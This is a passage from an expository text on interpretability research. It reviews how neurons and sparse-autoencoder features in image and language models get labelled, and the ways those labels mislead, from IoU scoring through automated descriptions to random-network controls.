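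A correct formula can also score badly. "Black OR grey OR white" describes InceptionV1's black-and-white detectors well. But three colours of average prevalence cover about 27% of the pixels, so a neuron active on 0.5% of them can score at most 0.019.

### Why longer formulas score higher

The best score can't fall when longer formulas are allowed, because the single concepts are still among the candidates. A higher mean IoU is therefore weak evidence that the formulas describe the neurons better. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, rewrite the IoU in a way that makes the effect of an extra concept easy to see. In simplified form,

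$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{I}{A + E}$$

where *A* is the neuron's active area, *I* is the part of it that the formula covers, and *E* is the area that the formula covers while the neuron is off. Suppose that an OR adds a concept with *i* further active pixels and *e* further inactive ones. The new score is (*I* + *i*)/(*A* + *E* + *e*), and it is higher than the old one whenever *i*/*e* is greater than the old IoU.

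This threshold is easy to pass when the IoU is low. If "bullring" scores 0.05, adding another concept raises the score as long as the neuron is on at more than one in 21 of the added pixels. An unrelated neuron would be on at about one in 200. Even so, a concept can pass the threshold by chance if it has very few images, or because it tends to appear alongside the neuron's real feature.

Formulas only partly correct the label of the invented neuron that responds to blue. Suppose three quarters of the sky is blue, swimming pools cover 0.1% of the pixels, and the neuron is on at half of the pool pixels.

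| Label | Active area covered (% of all pixels) | Inactive area covered (% of all pixels) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.50 | 7.50 | 0.063 |
| Sky | 0.30 | 3.70 | 0.071 |
| Sky AND blue | 0.30 | 2.70 | 0.094 |
| (Sky AND blue) OR swimming pool | 0.35 | 2.75 | 0.108 |

The label now includes "blue", which is an improvement. But the formula limits it to skies and pools, although the neuron responds equally well to a blue shirt. The correct label has the lowest score of the four. Adding more blue objects to the formula would raise its score further without ever producing the simple description.

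La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially, and they recommend reporting several measures together. They compared single concepts with formulas of up to three concepts on the last layer of a ResNet-18. These are the averages:

| Measure | Single concept | Formula |
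|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of the active area that the label covers | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Share of the label's area where the neuron is on | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Similarity of the neuron's activity after hiding everything outside the label's area | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The IoU rises by more than half, but the formulas cover hardly any more of the active area and still leave 85% of it uncovered. The last measure, which comes closest to testing whether the labelled area drives the neuron, falls slightly. This drop may mean little because the scores vary so much between neurons, but there is no sign of an improvement to match the rise in IoU.

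La Rosa and colleagues also looked beyond a neuron's strongest activity, dividing its activations into five ranges and searching for a formula for each. In the lowest range, 93% of the neurons they sampled got labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the researchers call default labels. When they ran the method on untrained networks, every range got default labels.

The formula for the IoU explains why. If a neuron's activity has nothing to do with a label of prevalence *p*, the label covers a share *p* of the active area, and the expected score is

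$$\frac{ap}{a + p - ap}$$

This always increases with *p*, so the search joins common colours until the label covers as much of the collection as possible. In the ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range, where the labels had the least content, and 0.09 in the highest.

The beam search may also miss the best formula, because it drops concepts that score poorly at first but would do well in combination. La Rosa and Gilpin built a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the earlier results were not the best available. Their search removes this error, but it guarantees only the highest IoU, and in the invented example the label with the highest IoU is wrong.

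### Combining neurons instead of concepts

Formulas assume that the neuron is the right thing to name. In 2018, Fong and Vedaldi, in *Net2Vec*, started from the concept and asked which neurons in a layer represent it together. For each of the 682 Broden concepts with outlines, they trained a set of weights, one per neuron, to predict which pixels show the concept:

$$M(x) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\,[A_k(x) > T_k]\Bigr)$$

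The bracket is 1 where neuron *k* exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and *w* is the neuron's weight. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as showing the concept if this number is above one half. Fong and Vedaldi then compared the result with the best single neuron on images kept out of the training.

In the first layer of AlexNet, the weighted combination did at least as well as the best neuron for 91.6% of the concepts, and this fell steadily to 75.7% in the fifth layer. For some colours, combinations scored up to four times as high as the best neuron. When outlining concepts in the fifth layer, the results stopped improving at about eight neurons for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The combinations mostly failed for concepts with few training images or for objects that fill less than 1% of the picture.

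These results show that a layer can hold information about a concept even if no single neuron detects it. Suppose one neuron responds to blue, another to smooth surfaces and a third to soft gradients. A weighted combination of the three could outline the sky fairly well. The layer would then hold information about the sky, but a large weight for "sky" on the first neuron would not make it a sky detector, because it would still respond to blue.

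The single-neuron results support the same conclusion. About 15% of the first-layer neurons were each the best available neuron for outlining at least 20 concepts. Each of these neurons probably responds to one simple property that many things share, since it can't detect 20 different things in a small patch of pixels.

Net2Vec also depends on the list, because its weights come from training on outlined examples. A feature that nobody has outlined gets no weights. High-low frequency detectors might contribute to the outlines of many objects, but Net2Vec would never show what they respond to.

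### New words without new outlines

Several later methods avoid hand-drawn annotations by using models trained on images and text. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) compares the main ones. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP, a model that can score how well a phrase fits a picture. The researcher can supply any set of images and any list of phrases. CLIP scores every image against every phrase, which gives each phrase a row of numbers, one per image. The neuron's activations on the same images form another row, and the method labels the neuron with the phrase whose row is most similar.

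A researcher can therefore add "whiskers" or "corner of a room" to the list by typing it. The program still can't choose a phrase that isn't on the list, and it still picks the best match even if every match is poor. CLIP-Dissect also lacks some of the protection against wrong labels that outlines provide, because it doesn't use the location of the activity. A neuron that responds to the road in front of cars is active in the same photographs as a car detector, so CLIP-Dissect could easily label it "car".

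FALCON, another method from 2023, is designed to reduce such errors. It crops the images to the region where the neuron is active and looks for similar images that activate the neuron only weakly. If a car appears in both groups, "car" is probably the wrong word. However, cropping hides features of the whole picture, and the labels are still single words or sets of words.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) still uses outlines, but a model draws them. The user supplies a list of words, and a segmentation model labels each pixel with one of them. Unlike the segmentation model in the 2020 version of Network Dissection, this one accepts words for which it had no outlined training examples. The program then searches for formulas of up to three concepts in each of five activation ranges.

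On a network trained on places, formulas based on the model's outlines scored about as well as those based on human outlines. In the highest activation range, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones, a small difference given how much neurons vary. But the two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their concepts in that range. One neuron was labelled "CD player" with human outlines and "video player" with the model's.

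The larger gain came from a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart. No suitable outlines existed for its bird photographs, so scene images from the ADE collection were used instead. The resulting labels included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, though the bird photographs contain neither. These scores are excellent by Network Dissection's standards, but we can learn almost nothing from them about what the neurons do when the network processes bird photographs.

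La Rosa and Gilpin recruited 100 people to rate the labels from 1 to 5 for alignment, precision and relevance. A concept is aligned if it appears in the active regions, precise if it has the right level of detail, and relevant if it helps with the network's task. The table gives the results for the bird network in the highest activation range.

| Source of the outlines | IoU | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
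|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on ADE images | 0.052 | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Segmentation model with a fixed list | 0.029 | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Segmentation model with the user's words | 0.077 | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The user's words helped most with relevance. They included species, coloured parts and bill shapes, whereas the fixed list often gave only "bird". Raters still gave the fixed list the highest score for alignment, because "bird" is true of every picture. The researchers note that people without expert knowledge find it hard to give such a label a low score, even when most of the active regions show only heads or wings.

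The segmentation model repeats the original fault at an earlier stage, because it has to give each pixel a word from the list. An object with no fitting word gets the closest one available. La Rosa and Gilpin report that tall tanks were often labelled "arcade machine". The program then uses these mislabelled regions as evidence when it labels the neuron. Entries such as "other" and "background" can cover some of these pixels, but only if the segmentation model learned to use them. Because each pixel gets only one word, adding a word to the list can also change which pixels the other words are given to.

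A careful user can correct some of this. One neuron in the places network had a formula consisting of "trade name" and its synonyms, with an IoU of 0.093. After looking at the images, La Rosa and Gilpin suspected that the neuron responded to shops and shop windows, which weren't on the list. When they added both, the new formula included them and scored higher. An unsuitable word would have scored lower than the existing ones, so this procedure is safer than editing the label by hand. But it relies on someone noticing that the label is wrong and thinking of a better word, as people did before the process was automatic.

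### Descriptions written by a model

A model that writes its own descriptions needs no list of concepts. MILAN, from 2022, learned to do this from people's descriptions of 20,000 neurons. It searches for a description that is likely for the regions of the 15 images that activate a neuron most, but not for images in general. The second condition keeps it from giving generic descriptions such as "objects". Bai and colleagues consider MILAN unreliable on networks and images unlike those in its training data, which is small by current standards.

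Their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, trains nothing new and combines existing models in three steps:

1. It adds crops of the most active regions to the image collection, so that the strongest images include both whole scenes and details.
2. An image captioning model, BLIP, writes a caption for each of the images that activate the neuron most. GPT-3.5 Turbo reads the captions and proposes five descriptions of what most of them have in common.
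3. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, makes ten pictures for each description. The program runs these 50 pictures through the network and ranks them by how strongly they activate the neuron.

The program then compares the descriptions. For each one, it squares the ranks of the five best pictures and averages the squares, so that one strong picture can't decide the result. The description with the best average gets 4 points, the next gets 3, and so on down to 0. The program multiplies each description's points by the CLIP similarity between its pictures and the neuron's original images, and picks the description with the highest product.

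In a large study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, people chose Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best one more than twice as often as its closest rival's. Bai and colleagues report their largest gains, up to two to four times the quality of other methods, for neurons in intermediate layers. This makes sense, since a short phrase can describe things between a colour and an object, which Broden describes badly. However, the study measured which description people preferred, and the preferred description may not be the correct one. People had also agreed with the program on "sky" for an early neuron that might respond to something simpler.

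The third step can reject a description that fits the original photographs only by coincidence, which none of the formula methods can do. But it can only choose among the descriptions proposed in the second step, so if all five mention the sky, the label for the invented blue neuron will too.

Even if "blue objects" is among the five, "clear blue sky" could still be chosen as the label. The program summarizes a neuron's response to a picture by averaging its activation over all positions. A blue sky can fill the whole picture, while a blue shirt usually fills only part of it, so the sky pictures would probably rank higher. Scoring this way removes the IoU's penalty for common concepts but favours things that fill the frame.

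### Curves and frequency boundaries

None of these studies shows how well an open vocabulary works on the early-layer neurons that caused the most trouble. The three formula studies concentrated on the last convolutional layer. We can still work out where each method would do poorly.

A formula might improve the label of unit 372, the InceptionV1 neuron that seems to detect whiskers. If most of its activity on cats is on their faces, "cat AND head" would match better than "cat", because a cat's head covers a much smaller area than the whole cat. For a curve detector, the search would probably combine rounded objects, such as plates, wheels and clocks. A reader could guess from these that the neuron detects curves, but not which way the curves bend.

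With CLIP-Dissect, someone could add "curve" to the list, but almost every photograph contains a curve, and a single score for the whole picture doesn't show where it is. A neuron in an early layer responds to one orientation at particular positions. To tell two such neurons apart, CLIP would have to score "a curve that opens to the upper left" differently from "a curve that opens to the right", even in photographs whose main subject is something else.

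La Rosa and Gilpin found a related weakness in current segmentation models. Many of these models place the user's word in fixed sentences, such as "a photo of a" followed by the word. This works for objects and materials but produces odd sentences for patterns, which the models recognize less well. In the highest activation range, the researchers also found neurons for which human outlines and the model's outlines led to labels naming different objects, although the active regions had very similar patterns. The list had no word for the pattern, so neither version could name it.

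With Describe-and-Dissect, no one has to think of the label beforehand, but the captions must contain something related to it. The photographs that strongly activate unit 136, the high-low frequency detector, include a microphone, a hummingbird and a watermark. An ordinary caption for the first would be something like "a close-up of a microphone". A language model given only such captions might propose "close-up photographs" or "small objects on a blurred background". Either would be better than "hummingbird", but neither would cover the watermark or specify which side has the finer detail. A newer captioning model might mention the blur more often, but it would still be unlikely to mention which side has the finer detail, because people seldom describe pictures that way.

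Some neurons may have no short phrase that describes them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept broadly enough to include units of information that a network uses consistently but that have no natural description in human terms. It notes that researchers have barely studied such concepts, because most work focuses on concepts that people understand easily. A method that always returns a fluent phrase could make these cases harder to notice than Network Dissection does, since Network Dissection leaves some neurons unlabelled when their IoU is low.

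### Several descriptions for one neuron

One phrase cannot fully describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. OR formulas partly solve this, but they treat all their concepts as equal. Linear Explanations, which *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) summarizes, gives each concept a weight, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The concepts come from the image collection's own class labels or from scores by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The weights can show that a neuron responds more strongly to dogs than to cats. But a neuron that detects blue could still be labelled with a weighted list of blue things.

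The number of concepts a neuron seems to have also depends on how much of its activity the researcher examines. La Rosa and colleagues read the formulas for all five activation ranges of 128 neurons and judged about 85% of them to be polysemantic. Mu and Andreas found 31% when they considered only the strongest activity. For one neuron in La Rosa and colleagues' study, the ranges matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. Another responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activity rose. La Rosa and colleagues stress that these judgements are subjective. The default labels of weak activations may also account for part of the difference between the two studies.

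The newest methods of this kind are for language models. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) break a neuron's activity into simple components of meaning, group these, and revise each group's description by checking it against the neuron's activations. They report that the revised descriptions correlate better with the activations than descriptions written in a single pass.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a simpler procedure. PRISM collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activity, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe the 20 excerpts with the strongest activation in each group. It always forms five groups, even for a neuron that responds to a single concept. The five descriptions of such a neuron should be nearly the same, so PRISM measures how polysemantic a neuron is by how similar its descriptions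 are.

PRISM scores a description by generating texts that fit it and computing the neuron's AUC for these texts against unrelated ones. As a control, the researchers assigned other neurons' descriptions to neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL.

| Descriptions | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best of five borrowed descriptions scores as high as the neuron's own five do on average, so much of the best-of-five score's apparent success comes from having five attempts. The neuron's own descriptions still score higher in both columns, so they contain real information. But if the best one scores 0.85 and all five average 0.65, the other four average only 0.60, not far above the 0.52 for descriptions of unrelated neurons.

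## The same errors in language models

Studies of language models use word tags in place of Broden's concepts, because text has no image regions to outline. Linguists have been tagging words for decades. A part-of-speech tag marks a word as a plural noun or a past-tense verb, for example, and a semantic tag might mark it as a person's name.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token. Each position in the list is a neuron, so a neuron has one activation per token instead of a grid of activations per image, as in an image model.

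### Ranking neurons by tag

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) ranks neurons by how much they help to predict a tag. The method trains a linear classifier, which computes a score for each tag *t* from the activations *z* of all the neurons:

$$s_t = b_t + \sum_k w_{t,k}\, z_k$$

The classifier predicts the tag with the highest score, and the neurons with the largest weights for a tag, positive or negative, rank highest for it. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) uses the same kind of ranking and assumes that if such a simple classifier can predict a property from the activations, they contain information about that property. This assumption is reasonable for the layer as a whole, but a high rank doesn't show what a single neuron responds to.

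Suppose a neuron activates on every capitalized word in a text. Proper nouns, all capitalized, make up 10% of the words, and another 5% are capitalized only because they start a sentence. Two thirds of the words that activate the neuron are then proper nouns. If the tag set has no entry for capital letters, "proper noun" will probably be the best match, much as "cat" was for the whisker neuron.

A tag set can also lack the concept a neuron responds to. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* includes a second ranking that compares neurons across models without using tags. Several of the top neurons in that ranking responded to a word's position in the sentence, which neither part-of-speech nor semantic tags describe.

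The ranking also depends on the text. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) ranks neurons for chunking, the task of dividing a sentence into short phrases, on three datasets. Any two datasets shared only 15–21% of their top 1% of neurons. That is more than the roughly 1% expected from unrelated rankings, but a researcher who labelled the top neurons with a phrase type would still label mostly different neurons on each dataset.

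### A thousand clusters from BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, reversed the order by grouping words by BERT's activity first and then looking for names for the groups. They took 250,000 sentences from news articles and removed very common words, words that occurred only once, and function words such as "the". This left about 210,000 word occurrences, each with a list of activations in every layer.

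The clustering starts with every word as its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It always picks the pair whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. For groups *A* and *B* with *n* words each and average activations *μ*, the increase is

$$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

The researchers stopped at 1,000 clusters. They then tagged the words automatically and counted a cluster as a match if 90% of its words had the same tag. These are the results for BERT's last layer:

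| Predefined category | Clusters that match |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
| Upper or lower case | 229 |
| Semantic tag | 96 |
| Detailed grammatical category (CCG) | 87 |
| Type of phrase | 63 |
| Word group in the dictionary WordNet | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |
| Shared sequence of letters | 20 |
| Psychological word category (LIWC) | 15 |
| Shared suffix | 5 |

These counts add up to 886, so at least 114 of the 1,000 clusters matched nothing. The counts don't give the exact number, because a cluster can match several categories, but it can't be higher than 703, since 297 clusters matched a part of speech. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, about half of the clusters matched one.

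People did much better without a fixed list. Three annotators looked at 279 randomly chosen clusters, along with the sentences the words came from, and made up new labels when needed. They found 243 clusters (87%) meaningful. Of their 174 labels, 152 were about meaning, such as ice hockey or places in Germany. Most of the clusters that match no part of speech therefore seem to be meaningful groups that the tags don't describe. The annotators may have been generous, since people can often find some link between words after the fact, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

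A tag can match a cluster and still be too general to show what the cluster is about. One cluster contains decimal numbers used as percentages and another contains decimal numbers used for sums of money, but both match the tag "cardinal number" and so count as successes for the tag set. A third cluster groups "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper" and "Maid". "Noun" would be an accurate label, but anyone checking BERT for bias would want to know that it groups domestic jobs with female relatives.

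These clusters come from the activity of a whole layer, so they show gaps in the tag sets but not that any particular neuron has the wrong label. In a preliminary test on neurons, Dalvi and colleagues needed 74 neurons to predict the ordinary tag "person" but only 19 for the narrower category of Muslim names. The examples for the two categories came from different datasets, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, some neurons may well look more specialized with a finer list of tags than with a coarse one.

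### One neuron, three meanings

Even when people can choose any label, they can get it wrong if they see too narrow a range of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. They used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They measured each neuron's activation once per sentence, at the token BERT adds to the start, which is often used as a summary of the sentence.

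The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters pulled out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset suggests a clear label, but the three labels are unrelated.

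All nine published sentences contain a proper name, so "names" might be a better guess. But many other sentences contain names, and we can't tell from these nine whether those activate the neuron too.

To see how common this was, the researchers judged groups of ten sentences, with two people judging each group. They knew which dataset a group came from, but not whether the sentences were the top ones or a random selection. Some of the top sentences belonged to single neurons and some to random directions, which are mixtures of all 768 neurons in the layer.

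| Sentences shown | Number judged | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences are therefore real, in that random sentences seldom have them. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, and random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did. In AlexNet, by contrast, random mixtures did far worse than neurons. The two tests measure different things, and it is much easier to find a pattern that two people both see than to get a high IoU over a whole collection.

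The choice of dataset can decide a neuron's label. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 2 if a sentence contains a name, by 3 if it contains a quoted title, and by 3 if it begins with a date. Few Quora questions begin with a date, so the top ones contain a name and a title, score 5, and are mostly about songs and films. In a set of Wikipedia sentences with few quoted titles, the top ones contain a name and begin with a date. They also score 5, but look like history. In novels with neither titles nor dates, the top score is 2. A person who sees only one of these datasets will label the neuron with the combination that is common there.

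Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion in BERT to how the model arranges sentences. If we treat each sentence's 768 activations as a point, the four datasets occupy separate regions, and a simple linear classifier tells them apart with high accuracy. A neuron's top sentences are the points furthest along one direction, so they come from a different region in each dataset. Nearby sentences also tend to be about similar things, so the top ten may share a topic just because they are neighbours, even if the neuron has nothing to do with that topic.

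The researchers tested the second part by comparing the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more when people had found a pattern (0.026) than when they hadn't (0.010). This supports the explanation, although both values are small and the difference wasn't significant at the 5% level in two of the four datasets.

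Unusual sentences also produce many of the top activations. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest account for 48% of all top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appears in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion remained when the researchers removed the furthest 1% of sentences, and even the furthest 10%.

Another reason to distrust a label from a single dataset is that it may describe only moderate activity of the neuron. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the ten highest activations don't overlap, so every top sentence in one dataset activates the neuron more strongly than any sentence in the other.

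This is an error of correlation, since the people could use any words they liked. Some of BERT's directions still have meanings that hold across datasets, but the top ten sentences are a poor way to find them. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five levels of activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from level to level. By chance, this should happen for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs. It happened for 23–30% within a single dataset and for 1.9% in all four datasets at once, which would be extremely rare by chance. The experiment covered only one model and mainly its last layer.

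### Labels written by a language model

Large models have far too many neurons and features for people to read the top sentences themselves. In 2023, researchers had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model, and this approach soon became standard. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, explain the usual steps, which work the same way for neurons and for the features of sparse autoencoders:

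1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record the feature's activation on every token.
2. Select the excerpts with the highest activations, usually with a few from lower ranges.
3. Give these excerpts to a language model, called the explainer, which writes a description of what they have in common.

To score the description, a language model uses it to predict the feature's activation on each token of other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that need less compute. In detection, the language model picks out the excerpts that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, special characters surround some of the tokens in each excerpt, and the model judges whether these are the tokens that activate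 the feature.

A wrong description can score well on such tests if the concept it names often occurs with the right one. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "wait", which is common in a model's step-by-step reasoning. The explainer takes 20 such passages and outputs the description "step-by-step reasoning". A detection test then uses 50 excerpts that activate the feature, all of them reasoning, and 50 random excerpts that don't, of which 5 are reasoning without the word "wait". The wrong description classifies 95 of the 100 excerpts correctly. If all 50 inactive excerpts were reasoning without "wait", it would classify only 50 correctly.

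*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) finds that cue words of this kind, including "wait", can account for features that seem to detect reasoning. The paper acknowledges that some features may respond both to a cue word and to the reasoning itself, that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, and that the apparent reasoning features can still be useful for changing a model's behaviour. Searching thousands of features for ones that detect reasoning also runs into the multiple comparisons problem, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out.

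The dataset illusion also has a counterpart in language models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses Serbian as a test because the same sentence can be written in either the Latin or the Cyrillic alphabet. Many features seemed to encode meaning regardless of alphabet, language or wording. But descriptions that held in well-represented languages often failed in Serbian, where features failed to activate, at up to four times the baseline rate within one language, on text that matched their descriptions. The descriptions don't indicate where they stop being true. The paper suggests reading them as claims about the kinds of text best represented in the training data.

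It is hard to tell how many automatic descriptions are wrong because nobody has correct ones to compare them with. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives a partial answer. The researchers trained models to describe features, using automatic descriptions as the reference, and examined 100 low-scoring cases. They attributed 43.5% of the errors to poor reference descriptions and 27% to the trained model, whose description was sometimes better than the reference. Poor descriptions are probably much less common among features in general, since the researchers examined only low-scoring cases.

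*DECODE* (2026) notes that a low score can mean either that the explainer did badly or that the autoencoder produced a feature with no clear meaning. Sparse autoencoders typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, but studies often check only about a hundred by hand.

Defenders of automatic descriptions don't claim that they are always right. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites earlier researchers who suggested treating the descriptions only as hypotheses about what a feature represents. This is sensible, but a catalogue of 262,144 hypotheses is much less useful than a catalogue of labels, and few people will check an entry before relying on it.

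### What activates a feature and what the feature does

A description can correctly identify the text that activates a feature but poorly predict how the feature affects the model's output. In an example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. The feature seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

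The researchers tried two ways of describing the effect. The first multiplies the feature's direction *v* by the matrix *W* that the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$w = W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The feature most directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. The second method fixes the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 short random texts, then records which tokens become more or less likely. In both cases, an explainer turns the list of tokens into a description.

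The researchers compared these descriptions with ones based on top excerpts, using thousands of features and neurons from four language models. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, and did the same with two random features. Another language model had to pick the text that fitted the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

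Descriptions based on top excerpts generally did better on the input test, and those based on effects did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining all three sources usually worked best overall. The researchers acknowledge that the output test was fairly noisy, so it is better for comparing methods across many features than for judging a single description.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, choosing only cases that passed both tests. In 41% the descriptions were similar. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, like business and war. In another 23% the effect was a broader version of what the excerpts showed, and in 13% there was no clear relation. For these features, a description of the input was often a fair guide to the output as well, which gives the standard method some support.

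In the business example, the description is correct but covers only half of what the feature does. This is a different error from a false correlation or a missing word. Describing a feature by its effects also misses some categories, because the method can only use tokens from the model's vocabulary. The researchers expect it to have trouble with features for position in a text, which part-of-speech tags also leave out.

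Top excerpts can't describe a feature that never becomes active in the collection. Researchers call such features "dead", and they make up as much as 29% of the features in some autoencoders for the model Gemma 2. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens that dead features promote or suppress to write new prompts. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features tested in autoencoders trained on the main stream of activity between layers, but only 9% in those trained on the outputs of one type of layer. The features that became active had lacked descriptions because of gaps in the text rather than in anyone's vocabulary. However, most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and a single token, so they show that a feature can be active but give little indication of when it would be in ordinary text.

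### Good scores for random networks

Heap and colleagues tested automatic descriptions with a control like the untrained AlexNet. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones.

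The random networks had learned nothing about language, but they still started from the same list of numbers every time a given token, such as "papers", appeared in the text, even if that list was random. The later layers change the numbers but don't necessarily make them resemble those for another word, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "papers" and little else. "The word 'papers'" is then an accurate description, and a language model can easily use it to predict where the feature will be active. In another control, the researchers gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

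To measure how far features depend on single tokens, Heap and colleagues used entropy. If *p* is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token *t*, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

The entropy of a feature's activity across tokens is 0 if the feature is active on only one token, and rises as the activity spreads over more of them. Entropy increased from layer to layer in trained models but generally stayed lower in random ones, so the random models' features didn't become more complex, even where their descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models.

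Some of the published descriptions from random networks are plainly wrong. One feature's top three excerpts all contain the token "Stark", as in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The explainer described the feature as nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it, which the excerpts don't support. It could have written "the token 'Stark'", so the error wasn't caused by a missing category.

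Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that this control isn't new and that the result is less damaging than it sounds. Single-token features are the easiest kind to describe, so a random network that has many of them should get good scores. Trained networks also have features that random ones lack, such as some that track position. Heap and colleagues agree with much of this. They found features with both high entropy and good scores only in trained models, and they mention an earlier study in which scores did distinguish trained one-layer networks from random ones. The difference was also clearer in their own smaller models. They claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find something real in trained models.

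That reply doesn't fully answer *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which randomizes part of the autoencoder rather than the language model. Autoencoders with either their feature directions or their activation patterns restricted to random values reached an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The paper also tests autoencoders on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of four designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. A description can therefore fit an autoencoder's feature well even if that feature didn't help produce the activity.

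## How to test whether a label is right

If a neuron detects buses, it should stay mostly inactive in pictures without a bus, and adding a bus to a picture should activate it. If the network also uses the neuron to detect buses, switching it off should mainly affect answers that depend on buses. A label can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

### Responses without the concept

To find out how often neurons respond when the object is absent, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, counted their hits and false alarms. They started with an AlexNet trained to recognize objects. They took 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly and recorded the responses of 5,210 neurons in its last convolutional layer and the two layers after it. They then compared several measures of how strongly a neuron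 favours one class:

- Precision is the share of the neuron's 60 most activating photographs that belong to the class.
- Class selectivity is the difference between the neuron's mean activation for the class and for everything else, divided by the sum of the two.
- Recall at perfect precision is the share of the class's photographs that activate the neuron more than any photograph from another class does.
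- Maximum informedness uses the threshold that best separates the class from the rest. It is the share of the class above the threshold minus the share of all other photographs above it.

The first two measures made some neurons look like excellent detectors. One had a precision of 97% for Monarch butterflies. But at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarchs did, so its recall at perfect precision was 8%, and no other neuron in the study did better. Of the 60 photographs that activated another neuron most strongly, 59 were Monarchs, but 72 of the collection's 1,241 Monarchs didn't activate it at all.

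The measures can also lead to different labels for the same neuron. One neuron had a class selectivity of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the photographs that activated it most strongly was orangutans, at 14%.

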